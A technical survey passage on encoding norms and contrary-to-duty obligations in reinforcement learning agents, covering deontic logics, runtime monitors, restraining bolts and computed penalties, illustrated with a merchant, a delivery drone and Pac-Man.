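The test uses a drone that carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in one of the other three directions. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas put a high reward on a checkpoint, which gives the drone a duty to reach it with probability at least 0.7. If the drone ends up north of its starting cell, towards a playground, it ought to return to the start with probability at least 0.6 so it can try again.

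They checked this secondary obligation as follows:

1. They forced the drone to move north.
2. They took the resulting state as the new starting point.
3. They checked whether the optimal policy from there returns to the start with the required probability.

The check succeeded, as *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha, 2024) also reports. The procedure can therefore be carried out, but the check covered only one formula in a tiny environment, with a reward chosen to create the primary duty.

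The paper describes the violation as a slip to the north, which doesn't quite fit the primary obligation. A drone that takes the best action, which has a 0.7 chance of reaching the checkpoint, has done what the duty requires even if the wind then blows it off course. Flying north on purpose would be a clearer violation. The formula that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check uses "north" in place of ¬A, so it doesn't distinguish being blown north from flying there on purpose.

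The timing of the obligations also matters in the general form. What an agent ought to do at a given moment in EAU depends on its optimal policies, not on what it is about to do, as in Rong and Ding's logic. If the whole formula applied at a single moment, a drone that stayed on course would also have the duty to turn back. The procedure avoids this by checking the second obligation only in the state that follows the violation.

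The same procedure would work for the merchant in the forest. A designer could place the merchant in a dangerous cell and check whether the optimal policy from there has it unload. The procedure would not work for the gentle murder puzzle, because there is no state to check between the violation and the repair. A conditional obligation could handle that puzzle by comparing only the ways of committing the murder. The 2020 logic had conditional obligations, but the 2022 paper left them for future work, and the 2024 paper mentions them without testing any.

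### Changing a policy to meet an obligation

The 2024 paper also considers what to do when the policy with the highest reward breaks a rule. The drone gets 10 points at the hospital and loses a point in every other cell, so the route with the highest reward is the shortest one, over the playground. The designers want it to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, written P≥0.75[G ¬playground].

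Shea-Blymyer and Abbas keep the reward function and adjust the policy's probabilities of choosing each action. They compute two gradients, which show how small adjustments would affect the expected reward and the probability of avoiding the playground. One method follows the average of the two gradients. Another raises the probability of avoiding the playground until it reaches the threshold, then raises the expected reward until that probability falls below the threshold, and repeats. As a baseline, they mix the original policy with the one that avoids the playground most reliably.

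| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Near 0 | 142 |
| Average of the gradients | Almost 1 | Just under 110 |
| Alternating gradients | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

Among the mixtures that met the threshold, the best was the most compliant policy, whose reward was also about 110. The alternating method earns more reward because it doesn't make the drone safer than the rule requires. Abbas and colleagues estimate that the method needs about 90 seconds to settle, and suggest that an agent could adapt to new obligations while running.

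The designers in this experiment impose the rule against crossing the playground from outside and treat it as non-negotiable. The model checker would not find this obligation, because the drone's best policy crosses the playground and so, by EAU's definition, the drone has no obligation to avoid it. Since the designers don't change the reward, the model checker would still find no such obligation after the update.

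Like the merchant's full compliance specification, G ¬playground gives the drone no guidance once it has broken the rule, so only the reward influences what it does next.

Another experiment shows that the drone's lack of memory can reduce the reward of a policy that makes a repair. Here the drone may cross the playground if it also visits the checkpoint, where someone inspects its cargo. A policy that visits the checkpoint has an expected reward of less than 40, because the drone can't remember the visit and switch to the shorter route afterwards. An extended decision process would give it this memory.

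### Policy improvement under a constraint

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy a formula such as P≥0.85[¬hazard U goal]. This formula requires the agent to have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without first entering a hazard.

Makarova and Abbas's algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula and goes through the states one by one. In each, it considers only the actions whose probability of success is at least the threshold, and switches to the most rewarding of these if that improves the policy. It stops when no single switch would help. They give a proof that the result satisfies the formula and is a local optimum, so any better policy would require changing several actions together.

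In a four-state example, the algorithm found the best policy. In a six-state example, it stopped at a policy with an expected reward of 26.03, although 78.71 was possible. Random exploration helped it move past suboptimal policies like this one, but for the hazard formula it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

The proof that every switch preserves the constraint has a gap. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and an agent reaches a junction with probability 0.6 and is then certain to succeed. A more rewarding action at the junction succeeds with probability 0.6, so the algorithm allows it. But switching cuts the overall probability of success to 0.36. To rule this out, the algorithm would have to check the initial state again before accepting a switch.

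Makarova and Abbas don't discuss contrary-to-duty obligations, and they set conflicts between norms aside for now. A contrary-to-duty obligation would apply in a state from which success is no longer possible, but their algorithm allows every available action there. An agent that has entered the hazard may therefore do whatever earns the most reward.

### When the reward is wrong

EAU can derive a duty to repair a violation only if repairing it is the most rewarding option left. Suppose the merchant's goods are worth 3 points and its designer deducts 2 points for resisting the bandits. Fighting then earns 1 point and unloading earns none, so the merchant ought to fight. If the deduction is 5 points, fighting loses 2 points, so the merchant ought to unload. EAU derives opposite obligations from the two deductions, even though the designer may have meant both to express the same norm.

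Shea-Blymyer and Abbas could reply that this is what the model checker is for. They hold that every reward function implicitly contains ethical and social values, which designers need to make explicit. If a check finds a duty to fight, the designer learns that the reward doesn't match the norm. This is a good defence of EAU as a tool for finding mistakes. But the designer must already know that the merchant should unload, so the standard for judging the result has to come from outside EAU.

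Makarova and Abbas give a more direct answer by distinguishing two rewards. The explicit one describes the agent's mission, such as finishing a care robot's tasks quickly. The other is an implicit "deontic" reward, and the agent is obliged to bring about whatever a policy maximising that reward would. A badly chosen mission reward then no longer produces bad obligations. But they never construct the deontic reward, and they suspect that for some obligations no step-by-step reward would work. Someone would then have to assign values to whole histories, which requires stating in logic which histories are best. They acknowledge that this is circular and seems to make the deontic reward unnecessary.

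Even if a deontic reward exists, the primary obligation alone doesn't determine what ought to happen after a violation. Two such rewards could both make it best for the merchant to stay out of danger but rank unloading and fighting in opposite orders. They would give the same result for norm 1 but different results for norm 2, so the designer also has to specify how the worse outcomes are ranked. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2024) considered integrating deontic logic into learning agents an open challenge and instead added norms to the reward, with a penalty for each violation.

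## Automata that count violations: normative restraining bolts, 2024

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas start from a reward and derive obligations from it, so a badly chosen reward yields bad obligations. A designer can instead write down the norms first and attach a penalty to each violation, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan did in 2024 in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. Each norm has its own penalty and its own automaton, which signals every violation. The design grew out of earlier work that attached rewards and penalties to temporal formulas. Researchers in business software had already built automata that respond to violations.

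### Monitors that demand compensation

Companies use monitoring software to check orders, bookings and other processes against rules as events come in. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2014), in *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring*, wanted such software to handle rules that matter only after someone has broken another rule, and compared these rules to contrary-to-duty obligations. Like the three-verdict monitor in the *Journal of Applied Logics* survey, their monitor gives a formula a final verdict, "permanently true" or "permanently false", once no continuation of the trace can change it. Until then, the survey's monitor gives a single inconclusive verdict, while theirs gives "temporarily true" if the trace so far satisfies the formula and "temporarily false" if not.

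A permanently false formula counts as a violation. Suppose a shop forbids customers to cancel an order after it has closed, which is G(close → ¬F cancel). This formula is temporarily true until someone cancels a closed order, and permanently false from then on. A second formula can then require a supplementary payment:

[G(close → ¬F cancel) is permanently false] → F pay

The condition of this formula is a verdict on another formula. De Giacomo and colleagues express such verdicts in linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which adds regular expressions to LTLf. A regular expression describes a pattern of steps, and ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if some stretch of the trace starting now matches ρ and φ is true right after it. LDLf can express rules that LTLf can't, such as a requirement that applies at every second step.

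They argue that LTLf is too weak because, in general, it can't describe the unfinished traces on which an LTLf formula could still come true. That seems too strong. LTLf can express everything that a finite automaton can check, except patterns that involve counting in cycles, such as "every second step". The automaton for "φ could still come true" is the automaton for φ with different accepting states, and changing the accepting states doesn't make an automaton count in cycles. In the shop example, LTLf can express the violation as F(close ∧ F cancel). LDLf makes the translation more direct, but LTLf can also express compensation for violating an LTLf formula.

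Another weakness of the payment formula above is that a customer could satisfy it by paying before cancelling. To rule this out, the 2014 report requires the payment to follow every prefix of the trace that contains the violation. But a violation is permanent, so the whole trace is one of these prefixes. Nobody can pay after the trace has ended, so no payment would satisfy the formula as written. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) corrects this by requiring the payment to follow at least one such prefix.

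The 2020 paper illustrates the corrected version with a ticket office. A customer may not both collect a ticket and cancel the registration, and one who does both must return the ticket afterwards.

| Event | Ban on collecting and cancelling | Duty to return the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | Temporarily true | Temporarily true |
| Customer accepts the regulations | Temporarily true | Temporarily true |
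| Customer cancels | Temporarily true | Temporarily true |
| Customer collects the ticket | Permanently false | Temporarily false |
| Customer returns the ticket | Permanently false | Permanently true |

Returning the ticket satisfies the second formula but doesn't erase the violation of the first. The monitor therefore distinguishes a repaired violation from an unrepaired one, and both from full compliance.

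However, it registers each violation only once. For the merchant in the forest, G ¬d becomes permanently false at the first danger, so a second danger changes nothing. If the compensation were F u, a single unloading would satisfy it however often the merchant returned to danger. The corrected formula also covers only the steps after a violation, so unloading at the same step as the danger wouldn't count. The 2020 software lets users weight each constraint and calculates how closely a process follows the rules, but it doesn't choose what the process should do next.

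### A price for each suspended norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, used weights to guide an agent's choices when its norms conflict. If every policy has zero probability of satisfying all the norms together, an agent that maximises this probability has no basis for choosing between policies.

In this method, a norm consists of an LTL formula and a positive weight w. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps a norm, the norm's automaton reads the step. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state and the agent incurs a penalty of w. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, with later penalties discounted.

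*Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) describes the cost of a trace in another way, as the weight times the discounted size of the smallest set of steps whose removal would make the formula true of the remaining trace.

The test case is a vacuum-cleaning robot in a building where a person moves around and makes messes. Some messes damage the robot if it cleans them up, and some can injure the person. The robot's norms have these weights:

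| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

Kasenberg and Scheutz don't discuss contrary-to-duty obligations, but their method handles the merchant's norms well. Making G ¬d true requires removing every step at which the merchant is in danger, so two such steps carry twice the penalty of one. With weights of 5 for staying out of danger and 120 for unloading, the undiscounted penalties are 0 for the clean trace, 5 for the repaired one, 10 for the repeated one and 125 for the unrepaired one. Each formula is still only true or false of a trace, but the number of steps that must be removed measures how badly the trace violates it.

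The method needs a model of the environment, including the probability of each outcome, so it doesn't suit an agent that learns by trial and error. Scheutz and Little later wrote in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that the work was feasible only in small domains and didn't represent obligations explicitly. Kasenberg had already acknowledged that LTL lacks the deontic operators needed for complex reasoning about duties. He also reported an algorithm that infers the weights from observed behaviour by searching for values that would make the best policy resemble it.

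### Rewards for satisfied formulas

The restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues works without a model and rewards an agent whenever an LTLf formula is true of the trace so far. They named the method after a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient.

The agent needs access only to the states of the automata, not to the facts that the formulas mention. One experiment used Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The agent received only the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction. The bolt kept track of the bricks and rewarded the agent for clearing the columns from left to right. The same bolt worked for an agent that could only move the paddle and for one that could also shoot at the bricks, although the two learned different policies.

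A bolt changes only the reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent satisfies the formulas, even after training. The experiments also gave the agent no chance to repair a violation. Their formulas described tasks to complete, and an episode ended as soon as the agent had satisfied the formula or could no longer do so. If the formula were G ¬d, the episode would end at the first danger, before the merchant could choose whether to avoid later violations.

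### Why rewarding compliance backfires

A compliance specification such as G(q → p) holds on any trace where q has not yet been true. An agent with a restraining bolt therefore earns the reward at every step before the norm applies. In experiments by Neufeld and colleagues, agents prolonged their episodes to collect more of this reward and got stuck in cycles.

They illustrate the problem with a small map on which the merchant starts in a dangerous area, with a rock, a tree and the market ahead. It earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it delivers. A norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the bolt pays r points for each step of compliance. They compare three policies:

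- **Obey:** fight off the bandits, take only the ore and deliver it. This brings ten steps of reward from the bolt.
- **Disobey:** fight off the bandits, take both the ore and the wood, and deliver them.
- **Stay:** keep trying to escape from the bandits, which never works. After 15 attempts, the merchant has taken the maximum damage and loses 50 points, but it has collected the bolt's reward 15 times.

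The discount factor γ is 0.9. Taking the wood is worth 50 points at once and another 100 on delivery six steps later. The merchant therefore prefers obeying to disobeying only if

r > 50 + 100γ⁶ = 103.14.

The merchant prefers obeying to staying only if the goods it delivers are worth more than the five extra rewards, which requires r < 59.99. No value of r meets both conditions. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the merchant's ordinary task.

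The first condition assumes that the merchant loses only one reward by taking the wood. But once the merchant has taken wood, the compliance specification stays false, so under the paper's definition of a bolt it loses the reward at all six remaining steps. A reward above about 22.0 is then enough to make it obey, and r = 40 meets both conditions.

The paper's conclusion still holds, because the merchant has a fourth option, which is to stall for a few steps and then finish its trip lawfully. Stalling is worthwhile whenever r is above about 21.6. Any reward large enough to stop the merchant from taking wood is therefore also large enough to make it stall.

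The original technique partly solves this by allowing a formula to include an atom, Done, that is true only when the episode ends, so that the agent receives the reward once, at the end. Stalling would then only delay the reward. But after entering danger once, a merchant with such a reward for G ¬d could no longer earn it and would have no further reason to avoid danger. The full compliance specification had the same fault.

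### One penalty per norm

Neufeld and colleagues' normative restraining bolt penalises violations instead of rewarding compliance, following Anderson's idea of defining obligations by their violations. Each norm has a penalty and a violation specification, which is the negation of its compliance specification. In the wood example, a merchant that stalls now gains nothing from the bolt, and any penalty above 103.14 makes compliance the best policy.

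The method covers punctual, maintenance and achievement obligations. In the table, q brings the obligation into force, p is what it requires and δ is the deadline.

| Type | Requirement | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | p is true whenever q is | F(q ∧ ¬p) |
| Maintenance | After q, p stays true until δ | F(q ∧ (¬δ U ¬p)) |
| Achievement | After q, p is true at least once before δ | F(q ∧ (¬p U δ)) |

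An agent violates a maintenance obligation if p is false at any step up to and including the deadline. It violates an achievement obligation if the deadline arrives and p has not been true at any earlier step since q. Fulfilling the duty at the deadline step is therefore too late, though it counts as on time under Broersen and colleagues' definition. If the trace ends before the deadline, there is no violation.

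The agent learns in an extended decision process with one automaton per norm. The automata read the agent's actions as well as the labels of the environment's states, so the specification for norm 2 can mention unloading directly. If the agent takes action a in state s, its reward is

R′ = R(s, a) − Σ rᵢ,

where the sum contains the penalty rᵢ of every norm whose automaton reaches an accepting state at that step. The designer can store each automaton's transitions in a table, so the agent doesn't need to run a theorem prover during training.

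Giving each norm a separate penalty matters for contrary-to-duty obligations. A merchant in danger incurs the penalty for norm 1 whatever it does next, but it can still avoid the penalty for norm 2 by unloading. If a single formula covered both norms, fighting and unloading would incur the same penalty.

### Resetting after each violation

Violation specifications begin with F, so once they become true they stay true. The automaton enters an accepting state and never leaves it. Without a correction, the agent would receive the penalty at every remaining step, even after it had stopped violating the norm, and further violations would not increase the penalty.

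Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its initial state. A maintenance obligation remains in force until its deadline, so its automaton returns to the state just before the violation. They compare the reset to Kasenberg and Scheutz's method of suspending a norm. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues built the reset into the definition of the extended decision process.

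The four traces show what the reset achieves. Suppose violating norm 1 costs 5 points and violating norm 2 costs 120, with no discounting.

| Trace | Total penalty with the reset | Total penalty without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired | 5 | 15 |
| Repeated | 10 | 15 |
| Unrepaired | 125 | 375 |

With the reset, the merchant is penalized once for each violation, and every trace has a different total penalty. Without it, a merchant that enters danger at step one loses 5 points at each of the three steps, whether or not it goes back into danger, so the repaired and repeated traces have the same total.

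The repeated trace now ranks above the unrepaired one, but only because of the penalties chosen. With these penalties, 25 visits to a dangerous area with unloading incur the same total penalty as one visit without it. If the penalties were 100 and 20, the repeated trace would incur a total of 200 and the unrepaired one 120, which would reverse their order. The designer therefore decides the order by setting the penalties, whereas norm-guided learning always ranks the unrepaired trace higher.

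For punctual obligations, the automaton returns to its initial state after every step. It stores no history, so the merchant's two norms don't enlarge the extended decision process. Subtracting 5 points for every step in danger and another 120 for not unloading would have the same effect.

Automata are useful for norms that extend over several steps, but resetting them after a violation can cause errors because the reset discards whatever else the automaton read at that step. In the quarantine example, suppose someone leaves quarantine on day 2 and tests negative on day 3 while still out. The automaton correctly reports violations on both days, but after the second it returns to the state in which quarantine is still in force, and the negative test is lost. It then keeps reporting a violation for every day the person is outside, whereas DeoTEL ends the duty on day 3. The automaton also misses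 later violations if the person is already outside when they test positive, because it reports one violation and then returns to its initial state, where there is no duty to quarantine.

A repair that is due one step later raises a similar problem. The rule that an agent must order medicine at the step after it finds the cabinet not full has the violation specification F(¬full ∧ X ¬order). If the cabinet is empty for four steps and the agent never orders, it misses the orders due at steps two, three and four. But if the automaton returns to its initial state after the violation at step two, it keeps no record that the cabinet was also empty at that step, and so doesn't count the missed order at step three. The agent is penalized for two violations instead of three.

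A designer could avoid these errors by applying the penalty and then moving the automaton to the state that fits the rest of the step. The errors don't affect the 2024 experiments, which include no maintenance obligations or "next step" duties.

### What the merchant learned

Neufeld and colleagues trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes on each set of norms. For the pacifist norms, they used the penalties of 5 and 120 and forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so that it couldn't avoid the first dangerous area. The merchant unloaded its goods there when the bandits attacked. It then avoided the second dangerous area, although going through it would have brought more resources. In 2022, the supervisor had produced this behaviour, but neither compliance specification had. With the bolt, the merchant learned the behaviour as part of its policy.

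Without the reset, according to the paper, the merchant would have ignored norm 1 at the second area because it would have incurred the penalty either way. But the result doesn't show how much the 5-point penalty contributed, because norm 2 also discourages the merchant from entering the second area, where it would have to give up its goods. A run with norm 2 alone would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report one. The weak compliance route from 2022, which went through both areas, suggests that norm 2 isn't enough by itself, but that route didn't come from a trained agent.

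Another experiment tested an achievement obligation: starting from home, the merchant must reach the market before sunset. Its violation specification is

F(home ∧ (¬market U sundown)),

with a penalty of 50. The merchant learned to take a shorter and less profitable route. Here the automaton does supply a memory, because sunset is a violation only if the merchant hasn't reached the market since leaving home.

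The paper shows one learned route for each set of norms and doesn't give average results over repeated training runs. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn these norms from separate penalties, but not how reliably it does so. Neufeld and colleagues also found the penalties by trial and error, a weakness they addressed in 2025 by computing the penalties instead.

### Permissions as refunds

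The bolt treats a permission as an exception to a prohibition, and implements it by refunding the penalty. The "environmentally friendly" merchant may not extract wood from trees, but may do so if it has none. This takes two formulas:

- F(tree ∧ extract), with a penalty of 100
- F(tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood), with a reward of 100

When the merchant extracts its first piece of wood, both formulas become true and their amounts cancel out. If it extracts more when it already has wood, only the first formula becomes true, and it loses 100 points. The trained merchant extracted wood exactly once.

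When a prohibition has several exceptions, the designer has to combine them in one formula with ∨, because separate refunds can add up to more than the penalty. Suppose a licence also permits the merchant to extract wood, and the designer adds a separate refund for it. A merchant with a licence and no wood would then lose 100 points and get back 200, so the bolt would reward it for doing something normally forbidden.

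A refund also doesn't cancel any contrary-to-duty obligation attached to the prohibition. In the robot-arm example, a bolt would have one penalty for the cube being in the centre cell and another for not leaving. A green sign permits the cube to be there and would trigger a refund of the first penalty, but the cube would still have to leave to avoid the second. Governatori and colleagues' plain detachment rule gives the same result. To get the other reading, in which the cube may stay, the designer has to add a second refund or make the obligation to leave conditional on there being no green sign.

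The Privacy Act raises a further difficulty because its ban on collecting medical information depends on a permission. Violation specifications contain only facts and actions, and a refund is a number added to the reward, so no other formula can identify it as a permission. The designer has to refer to the court order instead, as in Alechina and colleagues' formulas, so the violation specification for medical information is F(D ∧ ¬C).

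With this specification, a company that collects both kinds of information without a court order is penalized for collecting the medical information, even if it destroys the personal information. The bolt therefore avoids Governatori's paradox, but a person or a theorem prover must first reason about the permissions.

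## Setting the penalties: ordered norms, 2025 and 2026

A normative restraining bolt needs penalties of the right size, and in 2024 Neufeld and colleagues found theirs by trial and error. A designer can't adjust one penalty at a time, because the penalty each norm needs depends on the penalties for the others.

### How two penalties interact

The merchant's two norms show why. The following calculation, which doesn't come from a published paper, assumes one dangerous area, a safe route around it, and no discounting. The merchant earns g points more by going through the area and keeping its goods than by taking the safe route, and it loses v points if it unloads. The bolt deducts r₁ for being in danger and r₂ for not unloading there.

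1. Once in danger, the merchant loses v if it unloads and r₂ if it fights. It therefore unloads only if r₂ > v.
2. A merchant that enters the area loses r₁ and also the smaller of v and r₂. It therefore stays out only if r₁ > g − min(v, r₂).

Suppose g is 60 and v is 40.

| r₁ | r₂ | Does the merchant enter? | What would it do in danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | Yes | Unload |
| 25 | 120 | No | Unload |
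| 25 | 10 | Yes | Fight |
| 25 | 38 | No | Fight |

Cutting r₂ from 120 to 10 makes the merchant break both norms, because entering and fighting now incurs a total penalty of 35. Raising r₂ strengthens norm 1 only until r₂ equals what the merchant loses by unloading. Above that, the merchant unloads and never incurs r₂, so even if r₂ is a million, it is still willing to enter unless r₁ exceeds 20. With r₁ at 25 and r₂ at 38, the merchant appears to follow both norms, but it would fight if something unexpected put it in danger.

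### Prohibitions and prices

A prohibition is supposed to rule out an action whatever the agent would gain from it, but a merchant that stays out of danger only because 25 is more than 20 is still weighing the gain against the penalty. If the goods beyond the dangerous area become more valuable and g rises to 70, the merchant starts going in, although the norm hasn't changed. The same objection applies to any method that enforces norms through finite penalties, because a large enough gain can outweigh them.

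Waldner and colleagues tested both approaches on their robot arm. The law-abiding version rules out pushes it predicts will be illegal. A second version is allowed to make them, but each violation counts as 6.7 centimetres of lost progress, half the width of a cell. A third ignores the law. The table gives the results of 400 runs of each version, judged by the ban on the centre cell.

| How the robot treats violations | Reached the goal | Kept the cube out of the centre | Pushes into the centre, when the ban applied and a push could break it |
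|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 99.8% | 11.3% | 72.7% |
| Prices them | 95.8% | 44.8% | 20.4% |
| Rules them out | 66.2% | 65.5% | 7.4% |

Penalizing violations prevented many of them, but more than half the runs still had at least one. A larger penalty would presumably have prevented more. The success rates depend on more than avoiding the centre, because the law also requires a cube to stop moving if it passed through the centre on its way to a checkpoint. The robot that rules out violations always obeyed this requirement, while the one that is penalized for them obeyed it only 38% of the time.

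A designer can respond to the objection by setting r₁ higher than anything the merchant could gain. The merchant would still only be comparing totals, but no reward in that environment would be worth a violation. The penalty must also be finite if it is to guide an agent after a violation. If every route to the market passed through danger, an infinite penalty would make every route infinitely bad, and the merchant would have no reason to prefer one dangerous area to two.

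### Ranking norms and computing penalties

In 2025 Neufeld and colleagues introduced ordered normative restraining bolts, for which the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm computes the penalties. The work won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI. *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), their summary for a general audience on AIhub, gives a driving example. A car must keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind, and if the one behind comes closer, the car should slow down to leave more space in front. Because another driver can cause the car to violate the primary obligation, a penalty for that violation can't always prevent it. The car's response then depends on the penalty for not slowing down.

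The method treats each norm as a separate objective alongside the agent's task. An agent scores −1 on a norm's objective whenever it violates that norm, and the automata detect violations as before. Each policy therefore has a list of values, one for its expected violations of each norm and one for its expected task reward. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Convex hull value iteration finds the policies that are best for at least one choice of penalties. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly updates one number for each state, whereas this version updates a set of value lists.
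2. Among these policies, the algorithm looks for the one with the fewest expected violations of the highest-ranked norm. The second norm settles any ties, then the third, and the task comes last.
3. A linear program finds the penalties with the smallest sum that make this policy better than every other by a small margin ε.
4. The agent learns by Q-learning with these penalties.

In symbols, let V be a policy's list of values and w the list of penalties, with a final weight of 1 for the task. If π* is the chosen policy, the linear program minimises r₁ + … + r_N subject to

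w · V(π*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε for every other policy π on the convex hull.

The merchant with g = 60 and v = 40 has three policies to compare at the start:

| Policy | Violations of norm 1 | Violations of norm 2 | Task reward compared with the safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter and unload | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Enter and fight | 1 | 1 | 60 |

Staying out is best whichever norm ranks first. With a margin of 1, staying out beats entering and unloading if r₁ is at least 21, and beats entering and fighting if r₁ + r₂ is at least 61. Both conditions hold with r₁ = 21 and r₂ = 40, but also with r₁ = 60 and r₂ = 1, and both pairs have the smallest possible sum, 61. Under the second pair, a merchant that still ended up in danger would fight.

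The full linear program prevents this by comparing policies in every state, including those where the merchant is already in danger. Unloading must beat fighting in those states, so r₂ has to be at least 41. But Neufeld and colleagues compare policies only in the states where the agent can start, which they point out makes the program much smaller. In the example above, this shortcut drops the condition that makes the contrary-to-duty obligation effective. The shortcut is harmless if the best policy can't avoid the violation, or if chance sometimes causes it, because the response to the violation then affects the value of the starting state.

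### What the theorems guarantee

Neufeld and colleagues prove that, for any ranking of the norms, some policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of the highest-ranked norm, then of the second among the policies that remain, and so on. They also prove that any policy that maximises the total reward under the computed penalties does this. If every state has an action that is best for all the norms, one policy minimises the violations of every norm and the ranking makes no difference.

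The guarantee applies to an agent that has learned an optimal policy, and doesn't cover how close an agent gets to one after limited training. It also assumes that the automata report violations correctly, so the errors that the reset causes for some maintenance and "next step" duties remain.

Discounting also affects which policy is best. With γ = 0.9, an immediate violation counts as 1, while two violations ten and eleven steps from now count as 0.35 + 0.31 = 0.66. Minimising the discounted number of violations can therefore lead to a policy with two later violations instead of one immediate violation.

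The ranking determines whether the merchant's unrepaired or repeated trace is better, which the norms alone left open. If norm 1 ranks first, the unrepaired trace is better because it contains only one step in danger. If norm 2 ranks first, the repeated trace is better because the merchant unloads each time. The penalties only have to make the agent choose the best policy, so they may order the other traces differently from the ranking. An agent that moves to a new map may need new penalties even if its norms and their ranking stay the same.

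### The merchant with computed penalties

Neufeld and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment with the two pacifist norms, again forcing the merchant to keep moving towards the market. The algorithm computed a penalty of 2.9 for being in danger and 67.7 for not unloading during an attack, compared with the hand-picked penalties of 5 and 120. The merchant again unloaded in the first dangerous area and avoided the second.

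The ranking was irrelevant here because the norms never conflict. The merchant can avoid danger and still unload when it has to, and unloading doesn't lead to more danger. A designer could raise either penalty without changing the result, since no other policy has fewer violations of either norm. With penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, the repeated trace loses 5.8 points and the unrepaired one loses 70.6, even if the designer ranks norm 1 first.

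The 2024 experiment didn't show whether the duty to unload would by itself keep the merchant out of the second area. If that duty had been enough, the linear program could have returned a penalty close to zero for being in danger. The penalty of 2.9 suggests that the merchant needed a small extra incentive, although some of it may come from the margin ε.

In a second experiment, the merchant's two norms conflicted. The first priority was to reach the market before sunset and the second was to avoid danger, but every route to the market went through a dangerous area. When the only norm was to avoid danger, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second, even though the route through the second offered more resources.

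The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for being in danger, so the more important norm had the smaller penalty. The merchant already earns rewards for delivering goods and needs little further reason to reach the market, whereas the extra resources give it a reason to enter danger. The size of a penalty therefore doesn't show how important a norm is. Raising the penalty for danger far enough would make the merchant stay at home and break its most important norm.

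Computing these two numbers took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and just under 256 gigabytes of memory. The number of policies on the convex hull can grow exponentially with the number of states, including the states that the automata add.

The agent keeps a separate Q-table for each norm, so a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero. In a third experiment, a permission to extract wood took effect only after 15 steps, and the merchant took wood from the second tree but not the first. But the remaining tables still reflect the policy that the agent learned before the change, so the policy they produce afterwards may not be the best one. Suspending the ban on danger, like refunding its penalty, would leave the duty to unload in force.

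### Deep learning and the parked car

Tables are impractical for an agent with very many possible states. In 2026 Neufeld and colleagues therefore combined restraining bolts with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the values or chooses the actions. They used two standard algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). The network receives a description of the game and the current state of each automaton, so its output can depend on which obligations are in force.

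They also gave up strict rankings. Suppose a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk, so under a strict ranking the car would stay in the garage, regardless of what its passengers want or its other norms require. The merchant that circled near its home behaved in much the same way.

The 2026 method tries many combinations of penalties instead of computing them, trains agents with each combination and scores the results. The score is the agent's average reward, as a fraction of the maximum, plus a term for each norm. Each term is b^w times the norm's compliance rate, where w is the norm's rank and the compliance rate is 1 if there are no violations. A larger b brings the result closer to a strict ranking.

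Suppose the car's trip is worth 1 and carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of collision, and that avoiding collisions has rank 1. With b = 10, the parked car scores 10 and the car that makes the trip scores 1 + 10 × 0.999 = 10.99. With b = 2,000, the parked car scores 2,000 and the car that makes the trip scores 1,999. The choice of b therefore determines how much risk of a violation a trip is worth. This deliberately restores the trade-off that a strict ranking was meant to remove.

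Neufeld and colleagues tested the method in a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and two power pellets. The earlier "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, while a "hungry" norm requires Pac-Man to eat one before its score reaches 100, so Pac-Man cannot obey both. A contrary-to-duty obligation also requires Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating a ghost.

The table gives averages per game over 20 separately trained agents, each of which played 10,000 games.

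| Agent | Missed the hungry deadline | Ghosts eaten | Failures to stop after eating | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no norms | 0.727 | 3.644 | 3.388 | 85% |
| PPO, hungry and vegan | 0.036 | 1.032 | – | 82% |
| PPO, all three norms | 0.033 | 1.099 | 0.003 | 90% |
| DQN, all three norms | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.000 | 77% |

The PPO agent usually ate the one ghost it had to eat and left the others alone. It failed to stop after about 0.3% of the ghosts it ate, while the DQN agent always stopped. These results are more informative than the merchant experiments, which each show a single learned route, because they cover many training runs and a game that involves chance.

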